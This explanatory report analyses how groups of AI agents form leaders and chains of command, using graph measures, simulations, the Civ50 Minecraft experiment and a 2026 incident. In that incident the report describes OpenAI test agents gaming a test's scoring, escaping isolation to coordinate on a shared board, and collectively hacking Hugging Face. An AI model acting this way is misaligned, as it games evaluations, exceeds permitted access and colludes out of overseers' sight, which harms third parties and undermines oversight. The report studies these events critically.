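# Limiting self-organised hierarchy among AI systems, and the problem of defining an allowed level

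## What does it mean for AI systems to organise themselves into a hierarchy?

Self-organised hierarchy among AI systems is a ranking of agents, or a chain of command between them, that arises from the agents' own interactions rather than from a designer's plan. Research on it draws on computer science, where researchers have compared ways of organising cooperating programs since the late 1970s, and on sociology and network theory, which supply much of the vocabulary. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. An *orchestrator* is an agent that the designers have appointed to assign work to others. A *coordinator* also assigns work to others, but the designers have not appointed it to do so.

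Designers often set the hierarchy before the system runs. Anthropic's engineers, for example, designed its Research system so that a lead agent coordinates the process and delegates to specialised sub-agents that work in parallel. One common reason for doing this, given in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), is that clear authority ("who guides whom") and defined channels of communication reduce the indecision that can arise in a team of equals.

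Structure can also arise without such a plan. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) defines an organisation as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern a group's behaviour, and holds that every group of agents has one, even if only implicitly. One of its examples is the contract net, a bidding procedure from around 1980. An agent that receives a task either does it or splits it into parts and announces these to some of its peers. The peers bid, the agent picks a winner, and the winner can then do its part or split it again in the same way. Repeated often enough, this produces a tree of contractors and subcontractors that nobody designed. Hierarchy can also grow through cloning, in which an overloaded agent copies itself and gives the copy some of its work. If the copy is subordinate to the original, the group gains a layer.

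In both cases, engineers wrote the rule that let the tree grow, so the difference between a designed structure and a self-organised one is a matter of degree. A designer may fix the whole tree, fix only the procedure by which agents recruit each other, or give them only a way to exchange messages.

### Five relations that share one name

Zafeiris and Vicsek (2017), in *Why we live in hierarchies*, a book on the mathematics of ranked groups, found no compact definition of hierarchy that fits every use of the word. For groups of AI agents, the word covers at least five relations: who started whom, who assigns tasks to whom, who influences whom, who yields to whom when decisions conflict, and which groups contain which. These relations often coincide but don't have to, so a limit on one may leave the others unchanged.

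Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a programming tool, describes a simple case in which a main agent starts sub-agents, which do their work and report back to it. The record of which agent started which sub-agent is the *delegation tree*.

Assigning tasks is different from starting agents, because an agent can give work to an agent that it did not start. In the contract net, for example, contracts go to agents that already exist. In Claude Code's "agent teams", which Anthropic describes as experimental and leaves off by default, a lead manages several sessions, but the teammates also message each other directly and claim work from a shared list without another agent assigning it to them.

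One AI system can influence another without having started it or assigned it tasks. In the Columbia University master's thesis *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two separate copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, rate the sentiment of the same film reviews. Barkett then introduced one copy as "senior expert and team leader" and the other as "junior trainee", showed each the other's rating, and let both revise. The junior copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior copy in 24%, although neither had any authority to command the other.

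Ability mattered more than titles. When Barkett paired the model with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials whichever title it held. Giving it the senior title only made the stronger model defer about as often as it did. The experimenter assigned the titles, so the 59-to-24 gap is evidence of influence without command, not of models ranking themselves unprompted. Both models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

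In *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems*, Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues treat authority as whatever determines which decision takes priority when controllers at different levels reach incompatible decisions. It may be a right to veto, to override, or to set the limits within which others decide. In a top-down scheme, the higher level's decision prevails, as when a federal decree overrides a provincial law.

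Authority can also run from the bottom up. The higher level then gathers information from the whole system and issues recommendations, while the lower controllers keep full autonomy. Diaconescu and colleagues also describe a mixed scheme, "yoyo", in which the higher level sends decisions down, the lower levels send objections back up, and the higher level revises. They take these alternatives seriously because higher levels have information about more of the system but in less detail, so an order that is sensible for the whole may be unworkable for one part. A diagram with three layers therefore doesn't show which layer's decisions prevail.

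The remaining relation, nesting, holds between groups. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI safety, uses the term "hierarchical agency" for agents composed of other agents, such as a corporation and its departments. To tell a higher-level agent from a crowd, Kulveit borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether ascribing beliefs and goals to the collective helps to predict it. Hierarchical agency is present where this helps at two or more levels. Kulveit's larger claim is that AI safety lacks good mathematics for such cases. The right formalism would represent a company and its employee by the same type of object, allow them different beliefs, and allow one level to have goals about another, such as a company's aim of making its staff more loyal.

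Readers of Kulveit's proposal disagreed about its worth. One objected that the components of AI agents built on language models are not well modelled as agents themselves, so the frame would be of little use. Another gave the idea some content with a toy model, in which a choice counts as intentional if some belief and some goal together make it the uniquely best choice. Suppose two agents each decide by flipping a fair coin. Each agent's choice counts as intentional, since the agent might be playing a guessing game against an opponent whose move depends on its own. The pair's choice does not, because no belief and goal make their joint randomness uniquely best. If both agents make a fixed choice instead, the pair's choice also counts as intentional. The model is far from a theory, but it shows that a group can lack intent even when each member has it.

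Nesting and command are easy to confuse because one organisation can have both. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) lists an army made up of soldiers as a nested hierarchy and military command as a flow hierarchy, in which something (here, orders) passes along the links. Zafeiris and Vicsek add order hierarchy, which is just a ranking, such as a list of painters by the average price of their works. A ranking requires no contact between its members, and a league table of AI models is a hierarchy only in this sense.

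### Hierarchies and coalitions

A *coalition* is a set of agents that act together for a shared end, with or without a leader. Horling and Lesser describe coalitions as short-lived groups that form for a purpose and dissolve when that purpose lapses or too many members leave. They are typically flat, although one agent may represent the group to outsiders. A hierarchy, by contrast, needs some asymmetry between its members and may persist from one task to the next.

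Once a coalition has formed, other agents may deal with it as a single unit, and coalitions nested inside larger coalitions make a hierarchy of groups even if no agent ever gives an order. One reader of Kulveit preferred "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because coalitions tend to divide into sub-coalitions of the same kind, whereas a system with three layers doing three different jobs is hierarchical without repeating any pattern from one scale to the next. The distinction also matters when writing a limit, because a rule about chains of command would not apply to a flat coalition of any size.

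### Depth and span in a group of seven agents

Mathematicians represent such relations as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between some of them. A *command graph* has one point for each agent, and an arrow from each agent that assigns a task to the agent that accepts it. Here is a group of seven, in which every line runs downwards from the assigning agent:

```
            A
         /  |  \
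        B   C   D
       / \  |
      E   F G
```

*Depth* is the number of arrows on the longest chain from the top. It is two in this group, as in the chain from A to B to E. *Span* is the number of agents directly under one agent, which is three for A, two for B and one for C. If each agent also started the agents below it, the delegation tree and the command graph look the same.

If E then starts giving jobs to D and G, and they accept, E becomes a coordinator. The delegation tree stays the same because nobody started a new agent, but the command graph gains two arrows and its depth rises to three, from A to B to E to D. The command graph is also no longer a tree, because D and G each take work from two agents. An *approved link* is a line of assignment between two agents that a responsible human has permitted in advance. If no human had permitted E to direct D and G, the group now contains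 two unapproved links.

Depth is undefined when the arrows form a loop. If D passes a job to B, the arrows run from B to E to D and back to B, so the longest chain never ends. Zafeiris and Vicsek make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where each element beats another but none is at the top.

Seven agents can take many shapes, and the counts come out very differently:

| Arrangement | Depth | Largest span | Agents that assign work |
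|---|---|---|---|
| Star: A assigns to all six others | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| The group as drawn | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with E assigning to D and G | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Single file from A to G | 6 | 1 | 6 |

"Level of hierarchy" is ambiguous in this way. If it means the number of layers, the single file has the highest level. If it means concentration of authority, the star does, because one agent directs all the others. It may also mean how reliably agents do what the agents directing them want, which the table doesn't show. Two groups could have identical graphs even if agents in one treat every assignment as an order and agents in the other treat it as a suggestion.

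Zafeiris and Vicsek ask whether a star-shaped structure or a layered one is more hierarchical, and answer that it depends on the context and the function. Rank itself can depend on the activity. For example, pigeons in one flock have one rank order when they feed and an entirely different one when they fly. *Hierarchy depth in directed networks* (2013) aims to measure depth as a single aspect of hierarchy, without adding another definition. *Hierarchy measure for complex networks* (2012) proposes that a good measure could be the starting point for finding the best definition. There are several such numerical measures, none of them universally accepted.

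This ambiguity affects any rule that limits hierarchy. An *allowed level* is the most hierarchy that a rule permits in a group, stated in some measurable quantity. A maximum depth of two permits the star but forbids E's new role. If the rule instead sets a maximum span of three, the star is forbidden, while E's new role and the single file are both allowed. Either extreme can also cause practical problems. Horling and Lesser note that very flat hierarchies can overload the agents at the centre and very tall ones can delay information as it passes through the levels.

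### Self-organisation as a design aim

Forbidding agents to organise themselves at all would avoid these choices, but it would also give up the benefits seen in swarm robotics, which coordinates many fairly simple robots without central control. In ordinary engineered systems an emergent property is a bug to fix, but *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) describes emergence in swarms as "not a bug but a desired property". The robots have no pre-assigned roles, so the swarm can redeploy them as conditions change, and it has no central controller whose failure would stop everything. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) traces the main benefits of swarms to self-organisation, which it calls "a concept rarely used in engineering".

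Self-organisation and hierarchy are separate properties. The members of a swarm organise themselves but typically stay equals, whereas Anthropic's Research system has an assigned hierarchy. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment of swarms when they wrote, so the evidence for their benefits comes from laboratories and demonstrations. Even though control in a swarm is decentralised, they call for human monitoring and, if necessary, intervention, and for risk assessment of the swarm as a whole as well as of each robot. The useful question is therefore which self-organised structures to permit, and under what supervision.

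In *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review since published as *A new sociology of humans and machines*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues leave ethicists to decide whether all machines should be equal or whether we should allow status hierarchies, which might reflect and worsen existing socio-economic inequalities. Machines that share a space do not always form status hierarchies. The review reports that Wikipedia's editing bots treat each other more reciprocally than human editors do and show no status effects, although most of those bots follow simple rules and are very different from agents built on language models. Tsvetkova and colleagues also advise designers to use hierarchical organisation, together with modularity and negative feedback, to make systems of humans and machines more resilient.

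## Have AI agents formed hierarchies that nobody designed?

In 2026, at least two groups of agents built on language models developed lines of command that nobody had designed. One did so in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other did so in Civ50, an experiment in the video game Minecraft that gave 50 agents a common goal and no leader. Both groups had coordinators, but it is less clear how hierarchical either group was, and one press description of the July incident claims more than the published figures support.

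### The July 2026 incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked through about 1,300 transcripts, mostly using AI agents that they found unreliable.

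From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but this failed. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

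A defect in the test gave these agents a common goal. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the permitted way. Agents given such a task looked for other ways to pass, and a general method would help all of them. The attack grew out of this search, since most of the agents that joined were trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

### A founder and a successor

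The group began on the evening of July 8, when an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the task was impossible and posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder does not seem to have known that it had started the group. In its reasoning, it assumed that the other agents had discovered messaging at the same time as it had. Some agents had already been exchanging messages on another board for about five hours, but far fewer agents used that board.

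About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task arrived. It had much more of its computing budget left than the founder did, and the founder decided that the newcomer could "take over research". The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer gave itself a variant of the founder's name and, in its reasoning, called the founder its predecessor.

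Wijk and colleagues describe the newcomer as the founder's designated successor, but the founder alone designated it. The handover passed on knowledge and a workload but gave the successor no power over the other agents, who could take up its assignments or ignore them. The founder also kept working for a time, and it started the search for access to Hugging Face by asking on the board whether anyone had it. The successor became the busiest coordinator but never made that search a priority.

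### Workstreams and onward delegation

The successor wrote in its reasoning that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, most of them on three broad approaches to getting a passing score on impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues believe that these approaches took up most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack began. Many agents were already pursuing them before the successor assigned anyone, and it complained of "too many duplicate efforts", so part of its role was to divide up work already under way.

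Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. The clearest example is a project to find out how the scoring worked, which ran first without a coordinator and then with one. Agent 49903 proposed it on July 9, and some agents near the end of their budgets tried it on their own initiative. A few got results before the effort faded. The successor revived the project, appointed a series of owners to run it, and told them to recruit volunteers. Many attempts failed on July 10, but early on July 11 one recruit, with technical help from about half a dozen other agents, got a more informative result than the uncoordinated attempts had.

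This project's command graph has an arrow from the successor to an owner and another from the owner to a volunteer, so its depth is two. It is uncertain whether the extra structure helped, because later volunteers could also build on what earlier ones had learned.

Appointments did not always determine who did the work. The successor put another agent in charge of predicting when the agents' working environments would restart, but that agent made little progress. After waves of unexpected restarts, several other agents worked on the problem, and one built a monitoring system that worked.

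Smaller groups formed alongside these projects. OpenAI had given some tasks to more than one agent, and agents that found a duplicate of themselves on the board sometimes formed what they called "exact task teams". Several agents working on task 23619, for instance, told each other apart by adding a letter to the number, and left each other messages and status reports. In the exchanges that Wijk and colleagues describe, none of them directs the others, which makes such a team a flat coalition.

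### Holds, vetoes and owners

The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to pause, STOP to tell others to stop what they were doing, and VETO to block an action another agent had proposed. An *owner* was the agent responsible for a project or shared resource.

In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared while B was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it because it was unsure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked for a precedent and found that in an earlier emergency, agent C had waited for a set time and then acted. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

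Another agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan. The veto is poor evidence of restraint, because both agents were in a group that was hacking a company at the time. But the exchange does show one agent yielding to another that had not assigned it any work, which a command graph would not record.

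The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. A third noted in its reasoning that many agents were violating a hold, but that it would still obey it.

Agents also needed to know who had sent an order, but at first any agent could post under any name. On July 13, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign their messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had signed 429 messages between them. Wijk and colleagues believe that CDA23, the agent that introduced the scheme, wanted it largely so that agents could prove their identity when they gave a HOLD, a VETO or a go-ahead. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

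### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments could help the group only if an agent risked its own task. The successor often assigned a long-running agent to look for agents with little budget left and talk them into volunteering. One volunteer, 53927, announced that it would run a test and report back, and its transcript ends just afterwards. Within minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

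Recruiters argued their case as well as giving orders, so obedience does not fully explain this behaviour. One pressed a reluctant agent to honour its commitment, arguing that the agent had already lost its chance of a score and that the information would "save hundreds". That agent had earlier reasoned that it "should obey collective", then tried to delay, and finally decided to go ahead. Another agent had a very large budget left and doubted that ending its run early made sense. It agreed after other agents urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero.

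Agents could also refuse. Agent 49903, which had first thought of the scoring project, prepared its own experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents leaving the common work to others, and many agents shared results with no clear benefit to themselves. Willingness to help, which doesn't require a chain of command, therefore did much to hold the group together.

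### A "sprawling hierarchy"?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes the agents as having "organized into a sprawling hierarchy". In its account, the founder handed over to a "new boss", which assigned jobs across a swarm that had its own management rules. The handover, the assigned jobs and the rules are all in the investigators' report, but the numbers give less support to the idea that one boss led the whole group.

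The successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on July 9 and had dropped to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became busier. Wijk and colleagues treat these estimates as uncertain because they had to compare counts from two different methods. Even on July 9, other agents sent about 80% of the assignments. The successor's overall 10% came to hundreds of assignments, which implies that the others sent thousands.

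A tenth is still a large share for one agent. If all 1,200 agents had sent the same number of assignments, each would have sent less than 0.1% of the total. The group was far from equal, even though nobody ran all of it.

The successor's assignments reached more of the group than its share of all assignments suggests. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work from the successor, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the share in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The figure also counts an agent that accepted one job in four days the same as an agent that did nothing else, so it is best read as the share of agents the successor's assignments reached.

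Agents' reasons for joining the attack also suggest that orders played a limited part. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, allowing several reasons for each. The classifier listed interest in the scoring system for 97 agents and an assignment or a division of labour for 25. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, but moderate errors would not close a gap this large.

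Orders were also a minority of the messages on the board. For July 7 to 13, the investigators counted 3,810 messages of coordination, such as assignments, plans, holds and vetoes, compared with 19,261 questions or requests and 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas. These figures somewhat understate the number of orders, because the investigators sorted messages by their opening label and would have counted an assignment sent as a reply as information.

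### One leader or many

Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious thing the group did. The successor sent some assignments once the attack was under way, hoping that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task. It seems to have lost interest when the agents it had sent to look found no connection. An AI analysis for Wijk and colleagues identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. The table lists the coordinators whose roles Wijk and colleagues describe in most detail.

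| When | Agent | What it coordinated | How it came to the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 to 11 | The successor | The main projects to get a passing score | Inherited the founder's notes and had a large budget |
| July 11, morning | MARB051 | The start of the attack | Left another project, posted an alert and set up a place to organise the work |
| July 11, afternoon | JAN183411 | The later stages of the attack | Had just made a technical breakthrough |
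| July 11, afternoon | LILY | The division of the attack into "lanes" | Unknown |
| July 13 | CDA23 | Renewed work against OpenAI's own systems | Unknown |

Leadership therefore changed with the project, and at least one agent took the lead after achieving something the others wanted to build on. A command graph of the whole incident would probably have many agents at the top, each with its own followers, and many followers would have taken work from more than one of them. Axios' description is fair if "hierarchy" only means that some agents directed others through intermediaries, but the published figures count against a single chain of command over the whole group. Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for team structures but had little time to read the results, so the group's depth and largest span remain unknown.

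At about 01:30 on July 12, a large part of the group stopped running at once, including the leading coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Because many ordinary members stopped too, the drop does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators. Better evidence on whether it could work without its leaders is that CDA23 was coordinating the remaining agents a day later. The group had so many coordinators that stopping the busiest one would probably have left most of the assigning in place, though nobody tested this.

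### How far the structure was undesigned

Nobody designed the agents' roles, norms or succession, but their willingness to form such a structure may have come partly from OpenAI's training. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests from other agents as instructions. The investigators could not follow this up because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the role of training.

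Similar behaviour had appeared in a transcript from June 26, in which an agent discovers an earlier message board, seems to discuss instructions from another agent, and describes that agent as coordinating. OpenAI erased the messages on that board on July 6 and restarted its tests the next day. By July 8 new agents were exchanging messages, and within another day they had a coordinator. Some conventions also outlasted the agents that invented them. A later set of agents found the main board after July 13 and adopted the practice of signing messages.

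In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) discusses another message board that OpenAI agents were found using. Clark expects more capable agents to increasingly create their own channels and so form ad hoc collectives, which could more easily develop goals that their developers do not want. The repeated discoveries of such boards support the prediction that agents will create their own channels, but they are weaker evidence of hierarchy, because agents can share a message board for days without any of them leading.

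### Civ50

The Minecraft experiment was much smaller, and its designers did want the agents to work together. Y Combinator Labs, the research arm of a start-up investor, ran it with Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing groups of agents. The researchers published their report in late October 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*. They placed 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in one Minecraft world for three hours and told them only to build a thriving civilisation. The agents could message each other, run programs, store plans in a shared space and look each other up in a directory, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*. The researchers assigned no positions and set up no system of government.

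A leader emerged almost at once, without an election or any discussion of who should lead. The first name in the directory was Ada, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to her. She received 616 direct messages in a session of about 5,900 messages. She wrote a plan for the settlement and began to centralise decisions about building, storage and who did what. Other agents asked her permission before they acted.

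More specialised roles followed. The first night in the game killed 22 of the characters, though they lost little more than their equipment when they died. Ada later ordered the others to wait in lit, closed shelters until someone gave them a short, safe task. With so many agents indoors, food ran short, and the group appointed fishers, cooks, carriers and stock-keepers. An agent named Ines kept a record of who was hungry and which chest held what.

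Some of this organisation was absurdly elaborate. Four agents spent eleven minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. When Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent and a third agent ate it, the group held a review and required rations to go into labelled chests. The agents mentioned throwing in 7 messages before the incident and 125 after it, 85 of which were warnings. The colony never thrived, and Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* notes that the agents abandoned many ambitious early tasks after the first night.

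The set-up encouraged much of this structure. A shared goal and a shared world give agents reasons to coordinate, and the directory gave all of them the same obvious first contact. Ada most likely became the leader because she was at the top of the list, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that the agents chose her for her ability. The directory does not so easily explain why they kept asking for her permission, or why the group created so many narrow offices that the instruction had not mentioned. In the July incident, by contrast, the agents had no directory and no common assignment, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, so that incident is the stronger evidence that structure can arise without encouragement from the set-up.

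The concentration around Ada is also easy to overstate, since the 616 messages she received were about a tenth of the total. The successor gave out a similar share of the jobs in July, but messages received and jobs assigned are different measures. The stronger evidence for Ada's position is that agents sought her permission and that she gave orders to the whole colony. On that evidence, Civ50 came closer to having a single leader than the July group did.

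The same researchers set teams of GPT-6.1 Sol against teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in competitive games. Tom's Hardware reports that they concluded the GPT agents acted more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions fairly democratically. The GPT teams won six of seven matches in one of the games, Mindustry, which is a strategy game. Because GPT-6.1 Sol produced one dominant coordinator in the colony but a hive in the contests, the model alone does not determine the structure. The game and the arrangement of the group may matter as much.

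Civ50 was one run with one model, as Berliner Zeitung points out. It can't show whether such a group would settle on a leader in any case or only settles on the first name it reads. A repeat in which each agent saw the directory in a different order would distinguish between the two. The researchers have published their software, so others could run that test.

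## Why do groups of agents develop leaders and layers?

In Civ50, Ada probably became the leader because her name came first in a directory. In the July incident, the busiest coordinator began with little more than a predecessor's notes and a large computing budget. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) uses the sociology of disasters to analyse that incident, and describes a hierarchy that emerged among peers with no assigned roles. This description doesn't explain how such small advantages turned into leadership. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but have tested them mostly in simulations far simpler than either group. Most of this work explains why some agents gain more influence than others, and less of it explains why a group develops several layers.

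### How a small lead can become permanent

Suppose four agents, W, X, Y and Z, work through a series of jobs that each need one coordinator. W has coordinated three jobs so far, and the others have coordinated one each. The group prefers agents with more experience as coordinator. If an agent's chance of coordinating the next job is proportional to the number of jobs it has coordinated, W's chance is 3 in 6, or 50%. If the chance is proportional to the square of that number, W's chance is 9 in 12, or 75%.

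Both rules favour W, but they lead to different outcomes. Under the squares rule, one agent eventually receives all further assignments, which mathematicians call a monopoly. Under the proportional rule, all four agents go on receiving assignments for ever. Chance determines the value at which W's share settles, and that value is as likely to be below one half as above it.

*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives the exact condition for any number of agents. Let F(j) be the weight that the rule gives to an agent with j past assignments. Monopoly is certain if the sum of 1/F(j) over all j is finite, and impossible otherwise. The squares rule therefore always leads to monopoly, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65. The proportional rule never does, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit.

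We can see why this sum matters by giving each agent an imaginary clock that rings whenever the agent gets an assignment. The wait before each ring is random and averages 1/F(j), so busier agents tend to wait less. If the waits follow a suitable distribution, the chance that an agent's clock rings next is exactly the chance that the rule gives that agent.

Under the squares rule, W's average waits are 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, which add up to about 0.39, so its clock rings infinitely often within a finite time. The clocks of X, Y and Z do too, but each of their totals averages about 1.64. From some point on, every assignment goes to the agent whose clock finishes its infinite series of rings first, because the other clocks have rung only a finite number of times by then. That agent will probably be W, although one of the others can overtake it. The chance that W gets every assignment from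 now on is about 33%. Under the proportional rule, the average waits add up to infinity, so no clock ever finishes its series and every agent always gets another turn.

An agent can also keep a permanent lead without a monopoly. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* describes what happens between two competitors when the weight is the number of past assignments raised to a power p. If p is above 1, one competitor eventually gets every new assignment. If p is above 1/2 and no more than 1, both keep receiving assignments, but one eventually takes a permanent lead. If p is 1/2 or less, the lead keeps switching between them. The proportional rule has p = 1, so it produces a permanent leader, but the other agents keep their share of the work.

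A lead is hardest to reverse after many assignments have been made. In *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, if two competitors have already received a large number of assignments and one holds at least 52% of them, its share will very probably never fall to 51%.

It is unclear how strongly a past record attracts new assignments among real AI agents. In July, the busiest coordinator's share of the assigning shrank as others became more active, which strong feedback alone would not produce. The example assumes that only the record matters, whereas real agents run out of budget and move on to jobs that suit other agents better.

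### Small differences in ability

In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) studied how much agents must differ before an order forms among them. Their agents are simulated creatures that forage in threes, reproduce in pairs and die. Each has an ability score that is fixed for life, and the scores average 100 at the start.

When three agents forage together, one of them becomes the "speaker", a temporary leader. More able agents are more likely to get this role, and because the chance depends on the exponential of ability, even small differences in ability have a large effect. For example, three agents might have abilities of 101, 100 and 100. If the chance were proportional to ability, the best agent would be the speaker 34% of the time. Under the exponential rule, with its sensitivity set to 1, it is the speaker 58% of the time.

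More capable agents also tend to get more of the food and have more offspring. The offspring inherit an ability close to the more capable parent's, and random mutations raise or lower it. Mao and Tino varied the initial spread of abilities and the typical size of the mutations, and ran each combination 20 times for 30,000 steps. They recorded who listened to whom and used the network's *trophic incoherence* to measure how ordered it was. A value near 0 means influence runs through clear layers, and a value of 1 or more means it has no consistent direction.

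The size of the mutations mattered most. When it was 0.1 or less, incoherence stayed above 0.9 however varied the population initially was. At about 0.5, only some runs became ordered, while hierarchies formed reliably when the size was 1 or 2. In one final network, with an incoherence of 0.31, the agents fell into distinct tiers and a few had most of the followers, while another, with an incoherence of 0.99, had no tiers. Initial differences between agents mainly affected how the order began to form, although preliminary checks suggested that the order did not last if all agents began identical.

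Copies of one AI model start out nearly alike, but they develop differences in memory, tools and remaining budget as they work. These differences might have an effect like that of mutation in Mao and Tino's model, but that is speculation, since the hierarchies in their model depend on inheritance over many generations. Agents in their model do not become better leaders by leading. Mao and Tino also gave abler agents an advantage in the rules for choosing speakers, so their model shows the consequences of that advantage but is not evidence that AI agents give it to each other.

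### Imitation and attention

Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, tried to remove every built-in advantage from groups of language-model agents. Each agent controlled its own patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a shared canvas and could see all the other patches. The agents had equal access to the canvas, no coordinator and no assigned picture. Sessions had 9 to 25 agents and lasted about an hour.

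The experiment had four phases. At first, Auber set no constraints, and 25 agents drew elaborate, unrelated patterns. Auber then gave nine agents a word limit for describing the canvas and told any agent that couldn't stay within it to copy a neighbour. The patterns converged, and some agents were copied more than others.

In the third phase, Auber replaced the word limit with an aim taken from a theory of what attracts attention. The agents had to make the canvas "unexpected", meaning complex to produce but simple to describe. They began to finish each other's shapes, and several worked together to turn an oval and a cat-like figure into a cat drinking milk. The agents cooperated closely, but Auber describes no leaders.

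Leaders became easy to spot in the fourth phase. Another program now scored each agent on how well it predicted the effect of its actions on the canvas, and every agent could see the ranking and choose to follow the best predictors. Some agents led for long periods, until a new pattern became established elsewhere on the canvas and others replaced them.

Auber explains this as a feedback loop. An agent that predicts accurately attracts imitators, and as they copy this leader, the canvas depends more on what the leader does. That makes the canvas easier for the leader to predict, so its score improves again. The toy example has the same kind of feedback, with attention in place of assignments. But the loop breaks when something new appears, which may be why no leader was permanent.

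The ranking itself may have created the leaders. Auber raises this possibility and replies that unequal copying appeared in the second phase, before any ranking existed. That only partly addresses the concern, because agents in that phase were told to copy, though not whom to copy. Auber also did not control for an agent's position on the canvas or its place in the prompt. Either could have led others to copy it, just as Ada received messages because she was at the top of a directory. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so they may have predicted each other well because they think alike. Auber calls the results suggestive and proposes repeating the experiment with the scores hidden.

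Auber also hypothesises, more broadly, that asymmetry is an "irreducible" property of agents that predict and interact. This goes well beyond what these sessions show. The third phase is some evidence against it, since agents there coordinated well without clearly dividing into leaders and followers.

Attention has also become concentrated within groups that had definite tasks. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test of coordination among language-model agents, an agent counts as a leader once its incoming messages exceed the group's average by more than half. This threshold is low, and such leaders did not reliably help. On the hardest tasks, groups with a leader succeeded in 0% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups without one. *Silo-Bench* suggests that the central agent had more information than it could handle. The comparison also can't rule out that groups turn to one agent when they are already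 struggling.

### How the task selects a leader

The leaders on Auber's canvas changed with the pattern the group was drawing. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed similar changes in three simulated agents that had learned to push a box past obstacles to a target. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. Chen and colleagues rewarded them for pushing the box and moving it closer to the target, and penalised collisions. No reward depended on leading or taking a particular role.

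To find out who led, Chen and colleagues calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's position or speed changed slightly. An agent's score is

D(i) = sum over the other agents j of [ S(j, i) − S(i, j) ]

where S(j, i) is the sensitivity of agent j's action to the state of agent i. A high score means that the others respond to an agent more than it responds to them, and Chen and colleagues treat the agent with the highest score as the leader.

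In a run of 50 steps with the target at the top left, Agent 1, which started directly behind the box, led while the group pushed the box straight ahead (steps 0 to 11). Agent 2, which started on the right, led while they steered between two obstacles and turned left (steps 12 to 37). Agent 1 led again on the final stretch. When Chen and colleagues moved the target to the top right, Agent 3, which started on the left, led the turn instead. The leader was therefore the agent whose position mattered most at that stage.

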